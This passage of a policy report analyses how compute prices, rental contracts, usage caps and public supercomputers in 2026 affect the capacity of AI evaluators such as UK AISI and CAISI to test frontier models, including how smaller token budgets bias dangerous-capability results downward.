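|---|---|---|
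| Today's price | 50 million | 14 hours |
| 2 times | 25 million | about 9 hours |
| 3 times | 16.7 million | about 7 hours |
| 5 times | 10 million | about 5 hours |
| 20 times | 2.5 million | 2 hours |

Only the first and last rows are based on UK AISI's measurements, and both are rounded estimates for one kind of task. The rows between them are interpolated, and the true curve could bend anywhere in that range.

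The 0.65 also differs from the previous section's exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, which describes how tokens rise with task length. UK AISI calculated that exponent from the fewest tokens any agent used to complete each task. Reaching an 80% horizon is much harder, because a model must succeed four times out of five. According to the interpolation, doubling the measured horizon takes nearly three times as many tokens, while the most token-efficient success on a task twice as long takes at most about twice as many.

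The estimate might be too pessimistic if agents can adapt to a smaller budget. Evaluators usually produce a capability curve by truncating the records of long attempts, in which the agent had no reason to plan for a smaller budget. METR notes that someone with a day to finish a job plans it differently from someone with a week, and that an agent should ideally know its budget too. An agent that knew it had 16.7 million tokens might skip some checks and do better than the table indicates. METR says it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

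A tripled price would not be far beyond recent increases. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra used fewer tokens than competing agents on coding tasks, and Artificial Analysis found that on its main index, Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost. New models with higher prices are often more efficient, but in a shortage the price of the same model would rise with no efficiency gain to offset it.

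### Noise and bias

An evaluator with less money can make fewer attempts or give each attempt fewer tokens. Both save compute, but they do different damage.

Fewer attempts make the results noisier. If a model's true success rate on a task is $p$ and the evaluator makes $n$ attempts, the typical error in the measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a true rate of 30%, this is about 14 percentage points with ten attempts and 26 with three. The measured rate is not biased upwards or downwards, and the evaluator can report how uncertain the rate is.

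Noise can still hide a danger when the concern is whether a model ever succeeds. A model that breaks into a network in one attempt out of ten on average has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts, but only a 27% chance in three. Repeated runs also show how dependable a model is. The Hugging Face article cites an agent whose success rate on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs.

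Smaller token budgets bias the results downward. If a break-in takes at least 20 million tokens and the cap is 10 million, every attempt fails. Running a hundred attempts instead of ten would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. AISI says a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The higher rate could cross a threshold at which the model's developer or a regulator would have to act.

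The bias is largest for the newest models because they gain the most from a large budget. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million, so the smaller budget understated it by a little over 3 hours. For the best current models, the same small budget understates the horizon by about 12 hours. An evaluator comparing two generations of models at a low cap would underestimate the difference between them.

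If money is short, it seems better to cut the number of attempts before cutting the tokens allowed for each, at least for the newest models on long tasks. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten short attempts with one long attempt, using the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts produced at least one success on 61% of questions, compared with 42% for the single long attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro, the short attempts did better only at budgets of 23 to 30 million tokens, and newer models generally gained less from the split. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

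*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents 100 million tokens for each of fourteen open-ended problems and found that they improved quickly at first, but that continuing eventually yielded less than starting afresh. Its problems reward gradual improvement, whereas a network attack may require a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last. The best way to divide a token budget between long attempts and fresh starts probably varies by task, and an evaluator would need some large runs to find it.

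Irregular suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This ratio is very high at a tiny budget because almost no attempts succeed. It rises again at a huge budget because agents keep running after they have made a fatal mistake. The lowest cost per success is a good estimate of what an attack would cost an efficient criminal. But the budget that achieves it may be too small for the model to solve any of the hardest tasks, so it is less suitable for establishing what a model can't do.

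Because a small budget biases results downward, an evaluator can report its budget and present the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. UK AISI is also working on forecasting high-budget results from lower-budget runs, which would reduce the bias if the forecasts proved reliable.

### Where a small budget is enough

More tokens help very little on some tasks, such as HealthBench and perhaps defensive security. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared hacking challenges with investigations in which an agent searches security logs to find out how a break-in happened. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 76.1% of the hacking challenges with a limit of 80 cents per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. On the investigations, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The investigations are old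 and public, and some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the logs, which may partly explain the small gain.

AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack, and least where feedback is weak or absent. This is a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because hacking is one of the tasks where agents can most easily check their work.

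Test scores may always stop rising eventually as the computing budget grows. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from MIRI, a research group that works on risks from advanced AI, found a plateau in every release period it examined. The largest useful budget grew over time, so an evaluator would have to keep re-measuring where the plateau begins.

Spending more can also be wasteful. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%, according to the Hugging Face article. HAL's researchers found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs. These comparisons mix different models and supporting software, so they don't contradict the capability curves, which hold both fixed. Still, they mean that an evaluator with good engineers might recover some of the testing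 capacity lost to a price rise.

A larger budget will not help if the model refuses the task. In Kassianik and colleagues' hacking test, a $1.64 run of Claude Fable 5 scored zero because the model refused all 117 attempts, so the score does not measure its ability.

A cheap test can also be enough when the result is alarming. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the same hacking challenges in a run that cost about $42, so evaluators don't need 50 million tokens per attempt to conclude that it can hack. A success on a small budget shows that a model has a capability, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because the model might succeed with a larger budget. A shortage would therefore weaken assurances that a model is safe more than warnings that it isn't. UK AISI has sometimes deliberately kept its cap at 2.5 million tokens. According to a passage quoted by METR, models succeeded so often without the cap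 that their time horizons became impossible to calculate.

A shortage would also make misuse more expensive. If token prices tripled for everyone, a criminal with $1,000 could do less, and a test on an evaluator's reduced budget might fairly measure what that criminal could do. But the result would be out of date once prices fell, possibly while the model was still in use. It also wouldn't cover attackers with their own chips, or accidents like the July attack on Hugging Face, because a developer can give its own agents a far larger budget than an outside evaluator could afford.

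## Who gets chips when they run short

The example of a tripled price assumed that an evaluator could still buy as much compute as it could afford, but in the spring of 2026 many renters couldn't. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm that also helps customers find chips to rent, looked for 64 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Half the providers it asked had none left, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and most expected no chips of that generation to come off contract.

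Price decided who got chips in only part of the market. Elsewhere, it mattered more whether a customer already had a contract, could order in bulk, or was one the seller wanted to keep. Developers, who sell tokens rather than chip time, mostly rationed access with usage caps.

### Renting by the hour

Hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out AI chips through their general-purpose clouds, while neoclouds such as CoreWeave specialise in AI chips. Both offer some machines at a spot price, which moves with demand. Ornn, which publishes rental prices, put the spot price of a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100 and H200, at $4.08 an hour in April, up from $2.75 two months earlier. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal story, reported the figures. SemiAnalysis saw customers competing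 to pay $14 an hour for some of Amazon's Blackwell machines.

On-demand customers pay a posted price and can leave at any time. Providers change that price only occasionally, so in a shortage all the machines are rented before the price rises. New customers then have to wait, even if they would pay more than existing ones. By April, SemiAnalysis found no on-demand capacity available for any type of chip. Existing customers kept their machines despite price rises, and some divided their clusters and sublet the parts.

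### Long contracts and minimum orders

Most compute is rented on long contracts rather than by the hour. AI developers sign four- or five-year contracts for at least 50 megawatts of capacity, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. By April, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Anthropic has committed to spend $200 billion with Google Cloud over five years. Its contracts and OpenAI's account for more than half of the $2 trillion in unfilled orders at the major cloud companies, according to figures from The Information, a technology news site, quoted in Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

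In 2026 developers kept their older chips as they added newer ones, so small renters could not count on getting the older ones. SemiAnalysis reports that developers renewed their contracts on H100s and H200s, which kept those chips out of the short-term market. Some tenants renewed at the same rate they had agreed two or three years before, and some signed for another four years.

Smaller customers had to accept longer commitments too. Towards the end of 2025, CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to sign for at least three years instead of one. Some large neoclouds stopped renting out single nodes (servers, usually with eight chips each). A three-year contract outlasts many research grants, and one node is often all a small interpretability project needs.

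These terms follow from how neoclouds pay for their chips. Lenders typically put up 70 to 80% of the cost of a cluster, according to another SemiAnalysis report, *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). But first they want a hyperscaler with a good credit rating to promise to pay the rent, most often for five years. A neocloud that served many small customers instead would have to borrow without that promise, at about 10% interest rather than 5.6%. In the report's model, this cuts its pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

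A small customer can therefore offer a higher rent and still be turned down. In one of the report's illustrations, a GB300 rents for $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year contract. The one-year customer pays nearly 70% more, but the lender can't be sure that anyone will replace it when it leaves. In July Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some wanted the entire rent in advance. A year's rent for 64 chips at $6.75 an hour would be about $3.8 million.

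SemiAnalysis sells price data, advises lenders and arranges rentals, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But CoreWeave's new terms and complaints from startups fit SemiAnalysis's account.

### Sellers' own needs and favourites

Cloud companies use AI chips as well as renting them out. In April 2026, Holmes, Gardizy and Palazzolo reported in The Information that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting chips to their own teams and to bigger customers, leaving smaller firms to compete for the rest at higher prices. Some of these smaller firms weren't short of money, as they had backing from the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. The report is based on accounts from founders, investors and one person with direct knowledge. Microsoft and Nvidia didn't immediately respond to questions about it, according to MT Newswires' *Microsoft Tightens Grip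 on Nvidia GPUs, Pressuring AI Startups* (2026).

According to Holmes and McLaughlin's *Microsoft Rations Access to AI Hardware for Internal Teams*, Microsoft restricted other internal teams' access to AI hardware shortly before it announced Office tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4. At least one outside customer also described a long wait. If a company's own engineers can lose access to chips because of a product launch, an outside evaluator on ordinary commercial terms is unlikely to do better.

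Sellers can also favour small customers. Each week, Microsoft invites eligible startups to request a group of H100 and A100 chips for a short period, according to its *Startup GPU Cluster* page. If no capacity is free, the startup gets an email about future options. A similar programme might work for evaluators, who often need chips for only a few weeks. But cloud companies presumably help startups in the hope that some will become large customers, and few evaluators will.

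### What renters paid

Rents rose much more for some chips than for others. Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn's data to compare rents in late October and January, as Asianet Newsable reported. The last column shows how each rise affects an evaluator with a fixed budget.

| Chip | Rise in rent since January 2026 | Chip-hours a fixed budget buys, as a share of January's |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 35% | 74% |
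| B200 | 120% | 45% |
| H200 | 160% | 38% |

An evaluator that could work on H100s lost about a quarter of its chip time, while one that needed H200s lost more than 60%. The two chips have the same processor, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. The 800-gigabyte model from the interpretability example fits on one eight-chip H200 server or two H100 servers.

*Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen, late November) reports Ornn's H200 price as $6.53 per chip per hour, so the single H200 server costs about $52 an hour. Two H100 servers cost about $44 an hour at the $2.74 per chip that renters were paying in mid-October. The prices come from different months and perhaps different methods, but they suggest that older chips can be the cheaper way to study a large model, if the group can find them.

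In the week to 28 November, the implied rental price of Blackwell chips was $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for the newer B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These prices are more than twice Ornn's price for April, although the two sources may not measure quite the same thing.

One chip can have several prices in the same month. In April, the B200 cost $3.68 an hour in the table accompanying SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* reports that larger buyers paid an average of $3.82 in private deals, while the listed rate was $5.24. A customer too small to negotiate would have paid 37% more than the larger buyers.

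The gap was similar for the H100 in October, when it rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions but had a median advertised rate of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Indices based on large deals therefore probably understate what a typical academic group pays.

Chips also became more expensive to buy. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip that a small laboratory might own, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 in August 2026, according to The New Indian Express. A shortage of memory chips was one cause. CloudPe, an Indian cloud company, said it could shield its customers from part of the increase because it had bought many of its chips earlier, but it still expected chip rents in India to rise by 15 to 20% over the next 12 to 18 months.

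### Buyers of tokens met caps

Evaluators that test through a developer's interface buy tokens, and token prices did not follow chip rents. In September, while rents were climbing, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 20% less than Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra was priced higher than its predecessor, but it was also more capable, so the increase can't be attributed to scarcity alone.

Developers had reasons not to pass on the increase. They were competing fiercely for users, and the Wall Street Journal story describes raising prices as a dangerous move. Their long contracts also protected them from much of the rise in rents.

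In late March Anthropic cut the number of tokens its users could use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. One user of Claude Code, its programming tool, complained of hitting the limit in about 45 minutes after weeks of never reaching it. Anthropic also temporarily doubled the allowance outside peak hours, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*.

Other companies took similar steps. GitHub set new limits on its programming assistant Copilot in April, and users who reached them had to wait or switch to another model. Windsurf, a rival tool, introduced daily and weekly quotas. OpenAI began charging business users of Codex, its coding agent, by the token instead of by the message, so long agent tasks cost more even if the price per token stays the same.

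Most of these limits applied to subscribers, and outside testers usually work under separate caps. A price rise reduces how much testing an evaluator can afford, while a cap slows the testing down. Suppose an evaluator plans 100 attempts of 50 million tokens each, or 5 billion tokens in all. If the price triples and its budget doesn't change, it can afford only a third of the attempts. If the price stays the same but a cap allows 250 million tokens a day, it can finish all 100 attempts in 20 days, but only 15 in a three-day window before a model's release. A cap therefore does little harm to an academic study with no deadline, but it could ruin a pre-release test.

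Caps that apply only at busy times are easier to work around, because an evaluator can often run its agents overnight. Outages are harder to plan for. Anthropic's interface was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for nearly 23 hours. At the 99.99% that cloud companies usually promise, it would have been down for 13 minutes. An outage can spoil a long run, and an evaluator that doesn't notice will record the interruption as a failure by the model.

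### Developers ran short too

AI developers were short of compute too. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that she spent a lot of time looking for last-minute compute and that the company was giving up projects because it didn't have enough. OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free chips for coding and business products. Anthropic was buying capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others at the same time, which Ojha, in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*, takes as a sign that compute was still scarce even for the largest buyers.

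Developers had fewer chips than they had planned for, but no fewer than the year before. OpenAI's API traffic rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, though the company still had to turn work away. OpenAI could also close a product to free chips for something more valuable, which an evaluator with only one server cannot do.

The developers' shortage also made things worse for small renters. SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs with huge clusters on the way were also renting on contracts of under four years, the part of the market smaller customers depend on. The extra computing power a developer rents to fill a gap can be more than an evaluator uses in a year.

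### The market eased in November

Contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% in November, the first monthly drop on record for most of these contracts, according to SemiAnalysis, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply, not weaker demand. For most of the year, nearly all new chips went into long contracts, so there was almost no trade in rentals of under three years. By early December, buyers could again reserve up to 20,000 GB300s for a February 2027 start and negotiate the price.

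Some of the new supply comes from an Nvidia programme that is bringing more than 600 megawatts online with smaller cloud companies, mainly for contracts of one to three years. At SemiAnalysis's conversion rate, that is enough power for nearly 290,000 GB300s. SpaceX, which now rents out data-centre capacity, is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to offer some of it on short terms. About 300 megawatts became available to other customers because new US export rules forced out overseas ones.

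Nvidia had begun to tackle the lending problem by July. It guaranteed some neoclouds a minimum income for about six years, which made lenders willing to finance chips for short-term rental. In return, Nvidia takes part of any rent above the minimum. For example, suppose the guaranteed minimum is $3.68 an hour and Nvidia's share of the excess is 40%. If a customer pays $6.75 an hour, Nvidia gets $1.23 and the neocloud keeps $5.52.

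The fall in rents especially helped small renters. SpaceX cut its rate for smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, closer to what large customers such as Anthropic and Google had been paying. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that rents were falling for blocks of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for large, tightly connected clusters (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Musk sells both kinds, so his remarks aren't independent evidence. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* points out that his claim and SemiAnalysis's figure describe different segments of the market. Almost all evaluators are in the small-cluster segment, where rents were falling.

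Small buyers fared badly while nearly all new chips went into long contracts, but they gained quickly once some sellers had chips to spare, which is good evidence that small buyers don't always do worst. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) describes large amounts of compute coming up for rent at once, including chips that Anthropic was handing back. According to Sen, Anthropic had declined to renew a contract for about 50,000 H200s, although Musk had said a week earlier that it would probably keep renting from SpaceX.

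### How far 2026 stands in for a supply shock

The recovery in November depended on new chips, which would be missing in a supply shock. Nvidia's guarantee helps a neocloud pay for chips but doesn't increase the supply. Rents also fell before most of the new capacity had arrived, because buyers expected it. News of a blockade would presumably raise rents well before any data centre missed a delivery.

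Small renters would be especially exposed because their part of the market is small. In an invented example, large customers hold 90 of every 100 chips on long contracts, and everyone else rents the other 10 by the month. If deliveries stop and the large customers want to expand by 5%, the 4.5 extra chips they need would have to come from the small renters, who would lose nearly half of their supply.

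Few long contracts would expire soon enough to free up chips during a shortage. If the stock of chips has recently tripled and customers signed five-year contracts for most of the new ones, most chips would stay with their current users through a shock lasting a year or two.

However, the contracts may be less secure than they look. Musk says that SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic are relatively short-term and that either side can end them. SpaceX also develops its own AI model, Grok. In early December Musk was looking for outside compute to serve Grok to users, so that SpaceX could use all the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre for training. In a severe shortage, a supplier like this might take back chips from a rival, so developers that rent from competitors could lose computing power they already have, as well as missing out on growth.

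Developers might also have less money during a war over Taiwan than they did in 2026, when they could outbid almost anyone. The war might frighten off the investors who pay for their growth, and a developer that couldn't pay the rent on its chips would have to give some up. A government institute whose budget survived the crisis might then find compute easier to get than it was in 2026.

Data-centre power was also scarce in 2026. Microsoft lacked space with enough electricity to run the chips it could get, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). When power is scarce, data-centre owners have a reason to replace old chips with new ones that do more work for the same electricity. In a chip supply shock, few new chips would be available, so owners would keep the old ones running. Evaluators whose work fits on older chips might benefit a little,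 though they would have to compete with others seeking the same chips.

The memory shortage was the closest thing to a supply shock in 2026. In the first quarter, contract prices for DDR5, a common type of server memory, were on track to reach about five times their level a year earlier. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices by considerably more than the increase in their parts costs. Some neoclouds then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which left fewer chips to rent. So a shortage of one component can shrink the rental market even when AI chips are available.

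### The shortage of 2020–22

The chip shortage of 2020–22 combined a surge in demand with supply interruptions, such as factory closures during the pandemic. It affected cloud computing as well as cars and electronics. McLaughlin reports in *Microsoft Cloud Computing System Suffering From Global Shortage* that Microsoft's cloud ran short of capacity in March 2020, when companies switched to remote work, and some customers had to wait to launch or update their applications. Microsoft's data centres later operated with fewer available servers than normal because several crises coincided.

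Some anecdotal evidence suggests that small buyers waited longest. Tom's Hardware reports that Winterrose, a Microsoft executive who works with startups, said his whole job is begging for AI chips and has been since 2020. Because he gets chips for startups, he sees their difficulties more than those of other buyers. His complaint also covers years when chip deliveries were growing fast, which suggests that small customers can have trouble getting chips even when supply is not interrupted.

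The best-known losers of the period were large carmakers. When car sales collapsed in the spring of 2020, they cancelled their chip orders, and chip factories gave the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. Car sales recovered sooner than expected, but the capacity was no longer available, and some of the world's biggest manufacturers had to stop production lines while they waited for inexpensive parts. Their size didn't protect them once they had given up their place in the queue. An evaluator that rents chips only when there is a new model to test also gives up its place after every project.

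## How exposed each kind of evaluator is

Some evaluators rent chips, some use public supercomputers, some buy tokens from the developer whose model they are testing, and some work in the developer's offices on its systems. Many combine these sources, and a supply shock would affect each differently.

### Four sources of computing power

A machine that belongs to the evaluator, its university or its government is the safest source of computing power at first, because nobody can raise the rent on it and it keeps running when deliveries stop. Its users are affected only when it needs repair, expansion or replacement. If a machine had 5,000 chips and 3% of them failed permanently each year, it would still have about 4,700 after two years without spare parts, and most users would hardly notice. Retiring a whole machine is much more serious, because its owner might be unable to replace it.

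A shortage also brings more people to public machines, because researchers who can no longer afford to rent chips apply for free time instead. If twice as many people apply for the same number of hours, the average applicant gets half as much time.

An evaluator that rents chips by the hour meets a higher price at once, and one with a contract meets it when the contract runs out. If a contract lasts $L$ months and a shock of $t$ months begins at a random point in it, then

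$$P(\text{contract ends during the shock}) = \min\left(1, \frac{t}{L}\right)$$

If a shock lasts six months, an evaluator on a one-year contract has a 50% chance of having to renew during it, and one on a three-year contract has a 17% chance. A long contract is good protection, but the evaluator has to pay for the chips even in months when it has no model to test.

Evaluators that buy tokens depend on how much capacity the developer will spare for them. In 2026 developers mostly rationed tokens with usage caps, and a cap does the most harm when several testers share it. The earlier example had a cap of 250 million tokens a day, enough for five hacking attempts at UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens each. If five testers share that cap, each gets one attempt a day, or three in a three-day window before a release. Three attempts have a 27% chance of revealing a break-in that works one time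 in ten.

Evaluators who work on the developer's premises, or remotely on its internal systems, get the closest view of a model. They use chips that the developer already has and will keep running if it can, but they compete for them with staff who are training the next model or serving customers. Suppose a developer plans to quadruple its compute in a year and reserve 1% of it for outsiders. If deliveries stop, 1% will be the same amount of compute as it is today. To give outsiders the amount they expected, the developer would have to reserve 4% of its chips, when every internal team had also lost its expected growth.

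Where an evaluator gets its compute also determines which tests it can run. Evaluators can load an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, onto any chips with enough memory. They can't do that with an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic unless the company shares the weights. So even an evaluator with its own supercomputer normally needs the developer's chips for a pre-release test.

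### UK AISI

UK AISI is the best-funded agency in the world for testing advanced AI models, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026. The institute got £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give the period this money covers, but if spread evenly over three years, it would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

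A budget of this size can absorb a fairly large rise in prices. Suppose the institute spends a tenth of its £66 million on tokens and rented chips. If those prices tripled, it would need another £13.2 million a year to run the same tests. That is a lot of money, but the institute could find it by hiring more slowly or giving fewer grants, and the new funding would more than cover it.

The AI Security Institute can also use public machines. It lists "priority access" to over £1.5 billion of compute among its resources. That figure covers the whole public programme, which also serves scientists and companies. The programme includes the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a set of supercomputers for AI research. The most powerful, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call for applications from UKRI, the UK's public research funder. If every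 chip ran nonstop, the machine would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year.

UK AISI has used Isambard-AI for at least one substantial project. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* lists a study by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on how easy it is to poison an AI model, or corrupt it through its training data. Researchers who study poisoning usually have to train models on tampered data, so they need chips they control. A supply shock of a year or so would hardly disturb work like this.

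AIRR would fall behind the government's plans, but by less than a frontier developer would fall behind its own. The government intends to expand AIRR from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030 (one exaFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second). If growth were smooth, capacity would double about every 14 months. A year without new chips would then leave AIRR with 55% of its planned capacity, by the formula for a halt in deliveries, compared with a quarter for OpenAI.

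A complete halt in deliveries might even help the institute relative to OpenAI. In an ordinary year OpenAI's computing power quadruples while AIRR's grows by a factor of 1.8 on the smooth path, so AIRR's falls by more than half as a share of OpenAI's. That relative decline would stop while deliveries were halted.

Growth won't be smooth. The government expects its yearly spending on AIRR to rise until it passes £300 million in 2029, so it probably still has to buy most of the chips. Some older machines also need replacing, as most of the country's public research systems had no more than 18 months of life left in July 2025. In October 2026 Zenith, a new machine in Cambridge, replaced an older one, Dawn, in one of UKRI's access schemes. If a long shock had begun a year earlier, Zenith might not have arrived.

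The government buys from several suppliers to avoid relying on any one of them. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips, while Cambridge built Zenith with AMD. This helps if one chip designer has trouble, but it helps little if TSMC stops production, since Nvidia and AMD both depend on it.

Some of AIRR's future capacity will also come from cloud companies. The government sees cloud services as particularly suitable for inference and for sudden increases in demand, and evaluators need both before a major release. This cloud capacity would have the same weaknesses as any other rented compute. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that the Bristol centre is also preparing inference services on its own site. These would be safer than rented compute.

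Evaluators can't run a closed model on any of this capacity without its developer's cooperation. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, argues in University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* that national machines became essential when users overseas started losing access to major commercial models without warning. Governments can cause such a loss. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. During a similar episode, British researchers could keep studying open-weight models on Isambard-AI, but they couldn't use it to test the blocked models.

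### Whether the UK's promise would hold

UK AISI's claim on public computing capacity comes from the *UK Compute Roadmap*, which the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) published in July 2025. The roadmap divides capacity among three tracks. One is for general use by researchers, companies and public bodies, another is for large scientific projects, and the third gives dedicated access to UK AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies. These two bodies decide for themselves how to use their share.

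The government called this a guarantee but didn't say how many chips or hours it covers. The trade association techUK welcomed the Roadmap and said "more detail is needed" on the new allocation plans. The missing number matters in a shortage. The institute would know what it could rely on if it had a fixed share. If it has priority instead, it could ask for more as other sources run out, but that would take computing power from other users, who would presumably object.

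Demand from those users is already large. The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that more than 200 start-ups applied in three months and asked for over 67 million GPU-hours. That is 1.4 times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year if it did nothing else. Applicants may ask for more than they need, and they don't all need it at once, but ministers clearly felt pressure to respond, and in June 2026 the government doubled the compute available to these companies.

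Scientists want the same machines. Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects in its first year, and every call for applications was oversubscribed. The first open call drew enough demand in a few weeks to fill the machine for a year, according to TechInformed. A separate UK government call offers AI-for-science projects between 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours each.

The government has the power to put UK AISI first. UKRI's terms let UKRI and DSIT pause other users' access for high-priority projects and "urgent national requirements". A principle in the Roadmap also commits the government to using AIRR quickly in a crisis, such as a security scenario. Testing a dangerous model would seem to qualify.

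But the same principle also covers public health threats, so medical researchers might displace evaluators in a pandemic. In a war over Taiwan, the armed forces might displace both. The UK government also says that its allocation model "will not be static". Responsibility has also shifted since the promise. UKRI's rules for small allocations, updated in October 2026, now give the final decision to UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A department responsible for business might be more receptive to start-ups.

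The promise would probably survive a shock of up to a year, mainly because keeping it takes little computing power. If UK AISI wanted 500 chips around the clock, it would use about 9% of Isambard-AI, leaving a minister over 90% to divide among start-ups and scientists. The promise looks weaker in a shock that lasts several years. By then the machines would be old, and every group would have been waiting for the planned twentyfold expansion, which would not have happened.

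### CAISI

CAISI has a similar job to UK AISI and much less money. It had about $15 million for the financial year 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was one year's share of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances government IT projects. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff.

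IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs gives a rough idea of how much compute matters to a government evaluator. A limited version of the centre, able to run basic evaluations, would cost $26 million a year. A fully equipped one would cost up to $84 million. In both cases IFP starts from the cost of staff and overheads, then adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for compute. Compute is therefore a small share of the total:

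$$\frac{0.08}{1 + 0.10 + 0.08} \approx 6.8\%$$

| | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Total annual budget | $26 million | $84 million |
| Compute | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Extra cost if compute prices triple | $3.5 million | $11.4 million |

If the price tripled, keeping the same tests running would add about 14% to either budget. That would strain the centre's finances but wouldn't close it, because most of the money goes on staff, whose pay doesn't rise when chips run short.

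IFP's 8% is a planning assumption, though, and could easily be too low. The limited centre's $1.8 million would pay for about 180,000 hacking attempts at UK AISI's average of $10 each, but only 1,500 attempts that use a billion tokens and cost $1,200 each. As testing shifts toward long tasks, compute would take up more of the budget and a price rise would do more damage.

CAISI may soon get more money, though the amount is uncertain. The White House requested $27 million for it in financial year 2027, close to IFP's limited version. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. Transformer explains that a House rule limited the amount in this bill to $20 million, while a broader draft by some of the same lawmakers would authorise $100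 million.

The larger figure was still under discussion in late November. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, says that House Republicans hope to pass a bill authorising $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate decision.

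A second loan looks unlikely to fill the gap. Appropriators in both chambers want to give the Technology Modernization Fund $5 million for 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. That money would have to cover projects across the whole federal government, and it is half of what CAISI alone borrowed. Since 2025 the fund has also favored projects that will repay in full, which is hard for an agency that earns nothing from its tests.

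In an emergency, the Commerce Department might be able to act faster than Congress. IFP points to the department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically has tens of millions of dollars a year and can pay for one-off investments or a temporary increase in capacity. If CAISI could find a seller, a few million dollars from the fund would cover the tripled price in the table.

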